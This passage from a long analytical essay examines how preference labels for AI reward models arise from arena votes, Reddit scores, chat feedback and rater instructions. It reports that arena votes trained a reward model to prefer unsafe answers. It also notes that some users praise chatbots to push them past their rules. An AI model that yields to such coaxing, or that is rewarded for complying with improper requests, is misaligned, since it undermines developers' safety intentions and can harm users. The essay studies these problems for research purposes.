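- The voters declared a tie in 71.98 − 50.89 = 21.09%.
- The non-toxic answer won 100 − 71.98 = 28.02%.

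The 71.98% figure includes ties as well as wins for the toxic answer, so it is not the share of voters who favoured toxicity. A tie can mean that the voter found both answers good or both bad. Ties could equally count against the toxic answer, which failed to win 49.11% of pairs. It seems fairer to leave them out. The toxic answer won 64.5% of the remaining pairs, which is still a clear lead.

On the sensitive branch, the toxic answer won 86.84% of the time and the non-toxic one only 2.63%. Zeng and colleagues don't give the number of pairs, but these percentages could come from as few as 38, with the toxic answer winning 33, tying four and losing one. The moderation tool may also miss much of the toxic text, and the toxic answer could have won more or less often in the pairs it missed.

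### Do voters want toxicity, or just an answer?

The non-toxic answer in these pairs was often a refusal, so voters may have been rejecting refusals rather than favoring toxic content. This is compatible with the similar win rates in the two studies. Non-toxic answers won 35.5% of the decided pairs in EvalTree's count, and refusals won about 34.5% in Movva and colleagues' analysis. Both studies may largely have measured the same kind of vote.

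People also dislike non-answers when no toxic content is involved. In PRISM, an informative answer gained 44 points over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, and raters marked down models for not giving an opinion on a controversial topic. Arena voters took 21 points off answers for hedging. Many votes against refusals may therefore be ordinary judgments of quality, even when the developer would have preferred a refusal.

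Movva and colleagues tested whether a dislike of refusals explained voters' preference for sexual content. Answers that avoided sexual content lost 14 points, and the loss remained when the researchers held the refusal feature fixed. The effect also did not change when they removed the 8.8% of pairs in which either answer explicitly refused. Voters therefore preferred the more sexual answer even when both models had attempted the task, so a dislike of refusals can't fully explain the preference.

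This is a good check, but it doesn't show that voters wanted toxicity for its own sake. If someone asks for an erotic story, the tamer of two stories follows the request less closely, and voters may have rejected it for that reason. The arena's features are also hard to reconcile on this point. Avoiding sexual description lost 14 points, yet writing explicit content instead of refusing gained only 1, even though voters' dislike of refusals should have added to that gain. GPT-5's short descriptions capture the features only roughly, so it would be unwise to rely much on any one of them.

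A cleaner test would use harmless prompts and compare a plain answer with a gratuitously offensive one. Only voters who enjoy provocation, not those who merely resent refusals, should choose the offensive answer. Another test would offer a refusal, a mild attempt and an extreme attempt at the same toxic request. The count in EvalTree can't replace either test because it pools harmless and toxic prompts. So far, there is strong evidence that arena voters punish refusals and some evidence that they prefer sexual content when a prompt invites it, but neither study shows that they seek toxicity when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

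In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report refusal rates of 72–73% among both chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF and conclude that refusal is not a strong factor in human preference. Their data contain no arena votes, so this result doesn't contradict the findings about how arena voters treat refusals.

It is also weak evidence about HH-RLHF. The paper doesn't explain how it detected refusals, and a rate above 70% seems far too high for a dataset in which many people asked ordinary questions. Movva and colleagues found that only 26% of pairs differed on a much broader feature that included refusals, apologies and pleasantries. Equal rates also don't mean that raters ignored refusals. If raters favor refusals of dangerous requests and penalize refusals of harmless ones, the rates can still be equal. There are signs of this in HH-RLHF, where answers lost 14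 points for engaging with violent or illegal requests and 14 for expressing uncertainty or deflecting.

In a second test, Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model extra information about each answer and measured how much its predictions improved. The model's AUC rose from 0.74 with the text alone to 0.76 with a refusal indicator, 0.77 with length, 0.79 with a measure of similarity to the prompt, 0.80 with a toxicity score, and 0.84 with all four. Toxicity helped most, and in this dataset the more toxic answers were more likely to lose. But the test measures only what the reward model had failed to pick up from the text. A refusal is usually obvious from its wording, so the indicator could add little even if raters cared a great deal about refusals.

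One example shows how little a label reveals about the rater's reasons. A user asked for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The chosen answer suggested tricking a gullible pupil into handing over a wallet or phone. The rejected one half declined, then proposed filling the victim's locker with dog mess. Perhaps the rater found the first answer less disgusting, thought it a cleverer prank, or disliked the hesitation in the second. A researcher could accurately count this vote as either a win for the less crude answer or a loss for a partial refusal.

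### Changing the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues then tested whether a developer could use the refusal feature to repair the arena data. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest and flipped the labels so that the refusal counted as the winner. This changed a small part of the data, which came from two public releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 votes before filtering. They trained a reward model, based on the small language model Llama-3.2-3B, on the original labels and on the altered ones.

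The paper compares the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. Guessing would get 25% of the safety questions right. The model trained on the original votes got 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers quite consistently. The model trained with 1,000 labels flipped got 46.2%. The paper reports this gain of 37 percentage points as a 37% improvement in safety. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

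The experiment measured how a reward model scores ready-made answers. The researchers did not train a policy with it, so they didn't measure whether a chatbot would become safer. The improved reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. But the result shows that a fairly small set of votes, which a developer can find automatically, contributed heavily to the reward model's preference for unsafe answers.

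The same votes affect the leaderboard. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 labels flipped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. On the arena's scale, a 112-point gain would raise Claude's win rate against a previously equal model from 50% to about 66%.

Researchers can flip a label without knowing why the voter chose the answer. They decided that the refusal should have won, which is a judgment about how a model ought to behave. In many cases few people would object. In one of the pairs where the feature was strongest, a model declined to write a scene because it dwelt on the body of a cartoon character who is a minor. In another, the user wanted an interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it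 with some relish, and the other refused because the scene implied harmful acts. The voter who chose the interview may have wanted to see a chatbot do something forbidden, or just to read some black comedy. Whatever the voter's motive, a reward model trained on the flipped label learns that the refusal was better.

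## How the place of collection and its audience change the votes

Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and in the arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. This may be because people vote differently depending on who is watching. The audience setting (who the rater believes will see the answer or the vote, and on whose behalf the rater judges) varies a lot between the places where developers get their data, as do the effort of voting and the reward for it.

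| Setting | Who votes | Who can see the vote | What it costs | What the voter gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted labelling | Workers the developer has selected | The developer's staff | Minutes of reading | Pay |
| Reddit | Registered users who happen to read the thread | Everyone, as part of the comment's total score | One click | A say in which comments rise |
| Arena | The visitor who typed the prompt | The site, and the public if the site releases the data without names | One click after reading two answers | Free use of the models, their names after the vote, a say in the rankings |
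| Praise in a chat | A user in mid-conversation | The chatbot, and later anyone who reads the logs | A short message | Perhaps a more obliging next answer |

The number of conversations per person also differs. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 338,704 conversations from 143 people for HH-RLHF and 66,497 from 13,500 people for OpenAssistant, a dataset that volunteers built. The arena, the comparison site that the paper describes, had 243,329 from 90,051 people in January 2024. That is about 2,400 per person in HH-RLHF, five in OpenAssistant and fewer than three in the arena.

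One HH-RLHF worker with an odd sense of humour could therefore affect thousands of labels, while a similar arena visitor would usually affect two or three. The arena is more exposed to tastes that many visitors share. These figures are averages, and a few very active people may have produced a large share of the labels in any of the three.

### Turning forum votes into preference labels

Reddit users upvote or downvote individual comments, and a comment's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. Anyone who wants preference labels has to infer them from the scores.

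The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 such labels from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. According to the dataset card that Stanford last updated in 2023, the main obstacle is that early comments get higher scores simply because more people see them. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose one comment appears at noon and ends up with 40 points, and another appears at three o'clock and ends up with 60. The second had less time to collect votes and still got more, so SHP records it as the preferred one. If the noon comment had scored 60, the researchers would have left the pair out. (One of the card's numbered rules gives the order the other way round, but everything else on the card, including its description of the time data, fits this version.)

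This rule is a sensible correction, but it means the first comment on a post can lose pairs and never win one. If people post jokes faster than they post careful explanations, the rule removes some of the jokes' wins from the data.

The researchers chose forums where they expected readers to reward helpfulness, and left out posts with adult content. Both comments in an SHP pair must also have a score of at least 2. Readers therefore liked the losing comment less than the winning one, but seldom hated it.

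The two comments in the card's sample pair reply to someone who wants to take ten pounds of raspberries apart down to the individual seeds and has been using tweezers. One commenter suggests an enzyme that breaks down the tissue in fruit. The other says that raspberry stains fade, and hopes that "she gets lots of nice photos of these stains on her dress". The second comment doesn't help with the raspberries, but it's easy to see why a reader might upvote it.

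The Stanford researchers warn that the comment their labels mark as preferred isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources. They also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and come mostly from developed, Western and English-speaking countries. Scores are public, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so the labels may differ from those the same people would have given if they had voted independently. The researchers don't know whether seeing a score changes a reader's preference permanently or only temporarily.

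They also found that a model trained on one forum predicts votes poorly on an unrelated one, for example when it learns from cooking questions and then judges answers about cars. Users of each forum may have their own idea of a good answer. But the subjects differ too, and a model trained only on cooking may not know much about cars.

An earlier project at Microsoft used Reddit to teach chatbots to be engaging. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes DialogRPT, a set of models trained on 133 million pairs of Reddit comments and other text. About 41 million of the pairs were used to compare votes, and others were used to compare the number of direct replies or the length of the longest conversation that followed.

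To make the comparisons fairer, the team paired only replies to the same comment posted within an hour of each other, and required a minimum gap between their scores. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could not be the preferred one in a pair. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss in different notation, so DialogRPT learned from Reddit in much the same way as a reward model learns from paid raters.

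The three kinds of feedback favored different things. The number of direct replies and the length of the conversation had a rank correlation of 0.86, but votes had a correlation of only about 0.35 with replies and 0.33 with conversation length. A model trained on votes predicted replies poorly. Questions tended to start long conversations, while comments containing words such as "lol" or "awesome" got little feedback. This doesn't show that jokes get little feedback, since people write "lol" when somebody else has been funny.

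People often reply at length to someone who has annoyed them, so a long conversation with a companion chatbot can reflect annoyance as well as enjoyment. A developer could still reasonably choose conversation length as a measure, because users come to the chatbot for company. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, mention a similar shortcut from 2023, in which researchers used the length of users' replies to estimate their satisfaction.

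Gao and colleagues warned that a comment's score depends on its timing, its visibility, the size of the forum and other people's votes, as well as its quality. To get cleaner evidence, they showed people outside Reddit 1,000 pairs of machine-written responses, with five judges for each pair, and asked which response they would prefer to send or receive. This removed the public score. But the question combined two preferences that can differ, because a person may enjoy receiving a joke that they would never send.

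### What one early vote does to later ones

A comment may have a high score because it is good or because its first votes happened to be favourable. Observing a forum can't show which, so Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomised experiment on an unnamed news site where users vote on comments, which MIT News reported worked much like Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote.

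The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it. This is a relative increase, so if 50 in 1,000 viewers would normally upvote a comment, 66 would do so after an earlier upvote. The effect built up over time, and upvoted comments ended with scores 25% higher on average.

Downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but even more upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly. The final scores did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments.

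*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar study on Reddit itself, which found a rather different pattern.

| Experiment | What the researchers voted on | Final score after an upvote | Final score after a downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | Comments on an unnamed news site | +25% | No significant change |
| Glenski and Weninger | Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
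| Glenski and Weninger | Comments on Reddit | No clear change | −37% |

The sites' designs may explain the difference. Reddit ranks comments by score and by default shows only the top 200, so a downvote can move a comment where few people will see it, let alone upvote it in response. Muchnik's site ordered comments by time. Average scores on Reddit are also hard to estimate because a few comments get enormous scores. For upvoted comments, different statistical tests gave different results.

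An early vote can affect later votes by making a comment more visible or by changing what people think of it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, his own summary of the experiment, writes that upvotes and downvotes both drew attention to a comment and brought in more voters. But the share of upvotes also changed within groups of similar users, so the team concluded that some people had changed their opinion. A forum score therefore partly reflects readers' beliefs about other readers' opinions.

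An early upvote can create a preference label even when readers have no preference. If two equally good comments would each have ended with 20 points, and the later one happens to get an early upvote, the average effect from the first experiment would raise its final score to 25. SHP's rule would then label it as preferred. The SHP researchers recommend considering a filter that keeps only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score. This filter would remove the pair above, but not pairs in which a small early lead grew into a very large one.

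The researchers cast their votes at random, so on average those votes favoured no kind of comment. Outside the experiments, the first voters are people who read new threads, and their tastes count for more because their votes influence later ones. A one-line joke takes two seconds to read, so it may well get its first upvote before anyone has finished the long explanation below it, though neither experiment tested this.

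Some evidence counts against a special role for humour. Muchnik and colleagues found that upvotes on comments led to more upvotes under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under stories in the site's "fun" category or under economics, IT and general news. The effect also depended on whether users were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. Public scores may therefore amplify group loyalty more than amusement. However, the categories describe the news stories, not the comments, so a joke posted under a political story counts as politics.

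Asking voters whether other people's votes influence theirs is unlikely to settle the question. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said the influence was small.

### Votes in the arena

The arena removes the public score. A visitor who can't choose between the two answers can declare a tie or say both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It gives no criteria beyond asking which answer is better, because Chiang and colleagues thought it would be hard to get so many people to apply the same ones.

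Visitors get no money, but they get influence and free access to models that would otherwise cost money. Arena tells them on its help pages that their votes directly shape the rankings and that voting more makes the leaderboard more reliable. In an earlier version of those pages, LMArena also said that it may publish conversations and votes, but never with personal information. A voter can't easily win anyone's approval this way, except by posting a screenshot elsewhere.

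Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. Voting jumped whenever the site added a model or updated the leaderboard, so at least some visitors seem to follow the rankings like a competition. Some may want a favourite developer to win, and a developer's own staff have an obvious reason to want their models to win. Hiding the models' names makes it harder to vote on that basis.

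Most comparisons on LMArena end without a vote. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports over 3 million votes and tens of millions of pairs of answers served. If visitors are more likely to vote when an answer is very funny or a refusal is very irritating, the recorded votes will overstate how much visitors care about jokes and refusals. We can't tell from the published totals whether this happens.

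Arena voters write their own prompts, which gives them an advantage over paid raters because they know what they wanted. A visitor who asks about rice because they have some in the fridge has good reason to want the right answer. But a visitor who types a toxic request to see which model complies will vote for the one that does, and that vote is correct by the visitor's own standard. After the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high in 2024, Lambert read some of its battles and argued in Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* that the rankings mostly followed style and willingness to comply.

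Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes by asking graduate students at Berkeley to judge a sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students judged each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and spent three to five minutes on it, looking up facts. Visitors agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of battles. The two experts agreed with each other 90% of the time for one weaker model and 79% for the other. The researchers call the votes decent and think the remaining gap comes mostly from visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

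These agreement figures are less reassuring because the battles were lopsided, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Visitors chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and one expert chose it 89.4% of the time. Leaving ties aside, a visitor and an expert choosing independently at those rates would agree in about 75% of battles (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The measured agreement was 72.8%. In the other three comparisons of visitors with experts, agreement was between 5 and 12 points above chance.

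So visitors usually prefer the stronger model, which is enough to rank models on a leaderboard. But the check is much weaker evidence that an individual vote reflects the quality of an answer, and a reward model learns from individual votes.

#### Careless and hostile votes

Some visitors just want to use the models and may click anything. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much such votes could distort a ranking. They took 55,000 published arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, replaced some with random votes and recalculated the ranking, tracking three models.

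With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed at 21st. Shifts in opposite directions are what one would expect from noise among models with similar scores. In a second test, 10% of the votes were deliberately cast for the model under study, and all three models climbed at least four places.

This shows how sensitive the ranking is to bad votes, but Zhao and colleagues say they can't estimate the share of careless voters, because nobody has studied how the average visitor behaves. We also can't infer much about training from a change of five places in the middle of a table. In training, random votes weaken a preference without reversing it, as with the rice answers.

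Disagreement between voters doesn't identify the careless ones, because careful voters can also disagree widely. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students, who were keen and had unlimited time, to judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students rated each answer on five qualities, including reasoning, organisation and writing style. Their agreement never rose above about 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and on some qualities it was below chance.

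Chiang and colleagues developed a test for suspicious users. It measures how unusual each of a user's votes is compared with earlier votes on the same two models, then combines the results. They tried it on 25 users who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times and 25 who seemed normal. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second.

By late 2024, according to Zhao and colleagues, the arena was using a version of this test along with bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and filters for low-quality and very common prompts. About a month later, in 2025, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* recommended checking voters' identities, limiting how fast they can vote and getting better at spotting malicious activity. Its researchers were working with the site to strengthen it.

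These measures are mainly useful against bots and people who vote in bulk. Someone who votes twice, both times for the answer that made them laugh, will pass all of them. Even a frequent visitor who always votes for the funnier answer would look suspicious only if those answers tended to come from models that usually lose.

### Praise in the middle of a chat

Users also give feedback in their messages, by writing "great job", pointing out a mistake or rephrasing a question. Liu and colleagues studied such messages in two collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the arena's site, where people mostly test models. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs, and more of its users had real work to do.

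The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that praise was rare, while complaints and corrections were common, especially late in a conversation. They then used GPT-4o-mini to search many more conversations for feedback, and compared 1,000 user messages of each kind from each collection.

In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. In some of these exchanges, which the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, much of the praise came from users who were trying to get the model to break its rules and used praise to encourage it to go further.

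Users give this kind of praise to get a more extreme answer from the chatbot next. They are addressing the chatbot, and may not be thinking about the developer at all. A developer who records the message as a sign of satisfaction would reward the model for giving in.

The size of this problem is uncertain. The difference in toxicity was small, and GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels only 55% of the time when it sorted every message in a conversation into praise, complaint or neither. Refusals made up less than 3% of the model's responses, and they were about equally common before praise, before complaints and in general. So complaints in a chat, unlike arena votes, don't seem to be tied to refusals. After a refusal, people may just rephrase the request or leave.

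Liu and colleagues also tested whether such feedback helps training. They first used KTO, a method that doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. It makes a model more likely to give answers like those users praised and less likely to give ones like those they complained about. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. Higher scores are better on both.

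| Model | Feedback used in training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | LMSYS | 6.09 | 21.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | WildChat | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Mistral-7B | LMSYS | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | WildChat | 5.08 | 11.7 |

Mistral improved, especially with WildChat's feedback. Vicuna barely changed on the short questions and got worse on the hard ones. Vicuna was a chat model already trained to follow instructions, so it may have had less to gain from rough feedback.

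The team then tried to use the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the original answers to address them, for example by adding the labels a user had asked for on a chart, and the smaller model learned from the rewritten answers. For comparison, other copies learned from answers that GPT-4o-mini had written from scratch to randomly chosen prompts. With LMSYS data, using the complaints raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.37 to 6.68 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.9 to 24.5. WildChat data gave the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

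None of these tests shows whether praise for improper answers did any harm. Finding out would require training one model with those messages and another without them, then comparing how they respond to improper requests.

### Separating the audience from everything else

Reddit readers reward jokes and HH-RLHF workers don't, but the data can't show that this is because the readers are performing for each other while the workers had a job to do. The prompts, the people and the answers also differ between the two. People wrote both comments in each SHP pair, while a language model wrote the answers in HH-RLHF, so the jokes on Reddit may have been funnier.

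In both of Liu and colleagues' collections, WildChat and LMSYS, people were typing privately to a chatbot. The prompts that led to praise were the best written of all in WildChat and the worst written in LMSYS. Since the human audience was much the same, the difference more likely comes from why people were using the chatbots, or from the models they were talking to.

The upvote experiments are better evidence because only the displayed score differed, while the comments, site and users stayed the same. But they changed whether voters could see other people's votes, not who could see their own. Glenski and Weninger describe an earlier comparison of two websites, one that showed previous ratings before people voted and one that hid them until afterwards. Opinions on the first site tended to become either neutral or more extreme, but the sites may have differed in many other ways.

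A music study by Salganik and colleagues, described in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, used a better design. The researchers set up an artificial market of unknown songs and randomly assigned some participants to one of eight separate "worlds". Each world had its own download counts, which those participants could see.

Researchers could do the same with chatbot answers. Everyone would see the same pairs, but participants would be randomly assigned to vote in private, see a running total first, or vote knowing that other participants would see their choice next to their name. None of the studies above did this. If jokes gained votes only when others could see the choice, the desire for approval would be the likely cause. If they did equally well in private, amusement would be a better explanation. The arena results are weak evidence for amusement, since flippant jokes helped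 answers there even though voters are anonymous.

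## How instructions to raters change the labels

Developers have little control over why people visit a forum or a comparison site, but when they hire raters, they can choose what to ask them. If a developer asks "Which answer is better?" about the two rice answers, some raters will vote for accuracy, some for politeness and some for the joke. If the developer asks "Which answer gives safer advice?", a rater who laughed at the rude answer still has a clear reason to vote for the plain one.

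Instructions can specify the criterion, such as safety or clarity. They can also specify whether raters should judge on behalf of themselves, the person who wrote the prompt, or everyone the answer could affect. They can include a separate scale for enjoyment, so that raters can record that an answer was funny without having to rate it as better.

### What developers have asked for

In 2022, OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors written definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless answers. For borderline cases, it told them to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. Although this question doesn't mention jokes, it counts against the rude rice answer, since few people want a customer assistant to bring up their last relationship. A friendly joke added to correct advice would probably be acceptable, but raters would have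 to decide for themselves how much to value it.

OpenAI told raters to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A rater following these instructions could therefore prefer one answer when labelling training data and the other in the final evaluation.

Anthropic gave its workers less guidance for HH-RLHF, released the same year, and mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. In one of its two tasks, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful answer, which Anthropic then treated as the worse of the two.

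A red-teaming worker who picked the nastier answer purely for the thrill would therefore have given Anthropic the label it wanted. In the arena, the same choice would train a reward model to favor the nastier answer. Movva and colleagues found a 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF for engaging with violent or illegal requests. Part of that penalty probably comes from the question Anthropic asked rather than from the workers' own tastes.

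Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, who describe their dataset in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, deliberately gave raters no guidelines about what makes a good answer. In late 2023, 1,396 people talked to language models and rated their answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The instructions were about the subject of the conversation instead. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations of each of these types:

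- In an unguided conversation, the participant could talk about anything.
- In a values-guided conversation, the participant chose something important to them or something that represented their values, such as work, religion or family.
- In a controversy-guided conversation, the participant chose something people would disagree about in their community, culture or country.

The last two types made up 61% of the 8,011 conversations. This may be partly why an informal tone counted against answers so much in PRISM, since a joke is less welcome in a conversation about abortion than in one about pizza. An instruction can therefore change the labels by changing what people ask, even if it doesn't tell them how to judge the answers.

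PRISM also contains a rare attempt to record raters' reasons. After each conversation, participants rated the importance of reasons such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". Other reasons concerned factuality, helpfulness and creativity, and creativity was the closest the list came to humour. These ratings were only weakly related to what the same people had said they valued in an earlier survey. People may want different things in a real conversation than in the abstract, or they may not know why they chose an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the models, the conversations or the design of the task may also explain the gap.

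### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

Developers can write detailed guidelines so that raters apply the same standard, or leave the question open to find out what raters think. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. They argue that either can be right, but that developers should choose one on purpose. Otherwise they end up with labels that are neither a proper survey of people's views nor a consistent application of one view.

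To show how instructions change labels, researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
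| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ measures agreement corrected for chance. The percentages for the first and third groups look fairly good only because one label was much more common than the other. The figures in the table imply that people in those groups would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

The third group's results are the most useful for developers. Its members saw the same formal question as the second group, plus a definition, but agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal feelings did. The disagreements within both of these groups were also about mostly the same posts. Asking people to apply criteria seems to have made little difference until the researchers explained the criteria in detail.

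If this carries over to preference labels, adding the word "helpful" to the question won't do much to reduce votes for jokes. Raters would need instructions for when a joke replaces a fact, when it accompanies one, and when the user asked for it. The finding may not carry over, because labelling one post as hateful is a different task from comparing two answers. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are good, because raters can apply a bad rule consistently.

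Even long guidelines leave gaps, and Röttger and colleagues expect raters to fill them with personal judgment. They also cite an earlier experiment in which specially written prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but didn't eliminate it.

### Changing only the wording

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of steering people's choices. They used simple grid games instead of chatbot answers. In a typical version, a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants first learned the point values, then compared short stretches of play. Because the researchers set the points, they could check whether people's choices followed a particular standard.

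One standard, called partial return, adds up the points within each stretch. Another, regret, measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available ones. A lottery shows the difference: a winning ticket has a better outcome than a losing one, but buying either was a poor decision. Both standards fit the usual formula:

P(path 1 chosen) = sigmoid(points in path 1 − points in path 2)

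P(path 1 chosen) = sigmoid(regret of path 2 − regret of path 1)

A reward model that assumes the first formula will misinterpret the choices of people who use the second, so the researchers tried to get people to use whichever formula the algorithm assumed. Some participants saw each path's points or regret on screen, others learned to calculate them, and others saw a different question. The control groups in the question experiments saw "Which path do you prefer?"

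| Change | Standard it should encourage | People in each group | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure on screen | Points | 39, and 42 in the control group | Clear shift |
| Show the figure on screen | Regret | 43, and 42 in the control group | Clear shift |
| Teach people to calculate it | Points | 10 | Clear shift |
| Teach people to calculate it | Regret | 10 | Clear shift |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | Points | 10 | Clear shift |
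| Teach it in one game, then test in another | Regret | 10 | No shift |
| Ask "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points | 9 | Small shift |
| Ask "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 9 | Too small to distinguish from chance |

Training was much more effective than rewording, at least within one game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people. People taught to count points made choices that fitted the points formula better, but the reward model trained on those choices often did poorly.

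In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would consider both the points in a path and where it left the vehicle. People's choices did not shift statistically significantly towards that standard, but they did shift significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended. Developers should therefore test a new question before using it, even if its meaning seems obvious.

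These results only modestly support rewording the question, because each question group had nine or ten people and a preference for jokes is harder to define than a score in a game. However, rewording takes almost no effort, and in the original game both new questions led to reward models that produced near-optimal play more often.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their labels when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. This supports the idea that some raters vote to influence the model. Instructing raters to judge the specific answer for the specific user might discourage this, but none of the paper's experiments tried it.

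### Giving enjoyment its own scale

In 2022, Google had raters judge separately whether responses from its chatbot LaMDA were sensible, specific and interesting. A witty response could count as interesting. Raters using these scales might have given the rude rice answer credit for its wit and still rated it poorly as advice.

With separate scales, the developer can decide how much humour should count:

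total = usefulness + w · humour

Suppose the plain rice answer gets 5 for usefulness and 1 for humour, and the rude one gets 1 and 5. With humour weighted at w = 0.2, the plain answer wins by 5.2 to 2. For a best man's speech, the developer could set w at 2 and prefer a funny draft over a well-organised one. If raters cast a single overall vote instead, each applies their own value of w, which the developer never learns.

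Developers who want a funny model have the most to gain from careful instructions to raters. OpenAI, for example, rewarded playful language when it trained ChatGPT's optional Nerdy personality. A company that wants an edgy chatbot could ask raters to score accuracy and edginess separately, discard the inaccurate answers, and then choose the edgiest of the rest. If it asked only which answer was edgier, raters would also choose false answers that happened to be rude.

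Separate scales work only if raters can judge each quality independently. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each of the same answers contained, including factual mistakes, repetition, refusals of reasonable requests, and contradictions. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models and the rest by people.

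The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they were too rare in these answers to conclude much about them. A single overall score can therefore hide mistakes that matter, even when raters take the task seriously.

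The error questions also had problems. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly called these answers irrelevant more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions were to judge facts independently of the request. Raters seem to have found other faults in an answer once they had decided it was bad.

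For a second set of 1,500 answers, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound more or less assertive, or to use simpler or more complex language. They checked a sample themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), though that alone can't show which caused which.

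Hosking and colleagues also report a priming effect, in which something people have just seen or done influences their next judgment. This is a good reason to have different people give the overall rating and answer the error questions, as in their study. If the same rater does both, a question about factual errors may make them stricter about facts in the overall rating. A developer might welcome that, but the ratings would probably differ from those of people who saw only the overall question.

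Nobody in this experiment rated humour, so it doesn't show that a funny answer will seem more accurate, but it gives developers a reason to check. They could show one group an answer with a joke and another group the same answer without it, then ask both whether the facts are right. If the version with the joke gets higher accuracy ratings, rating humour on a separate scale hasn't fully kept it from affecting them.

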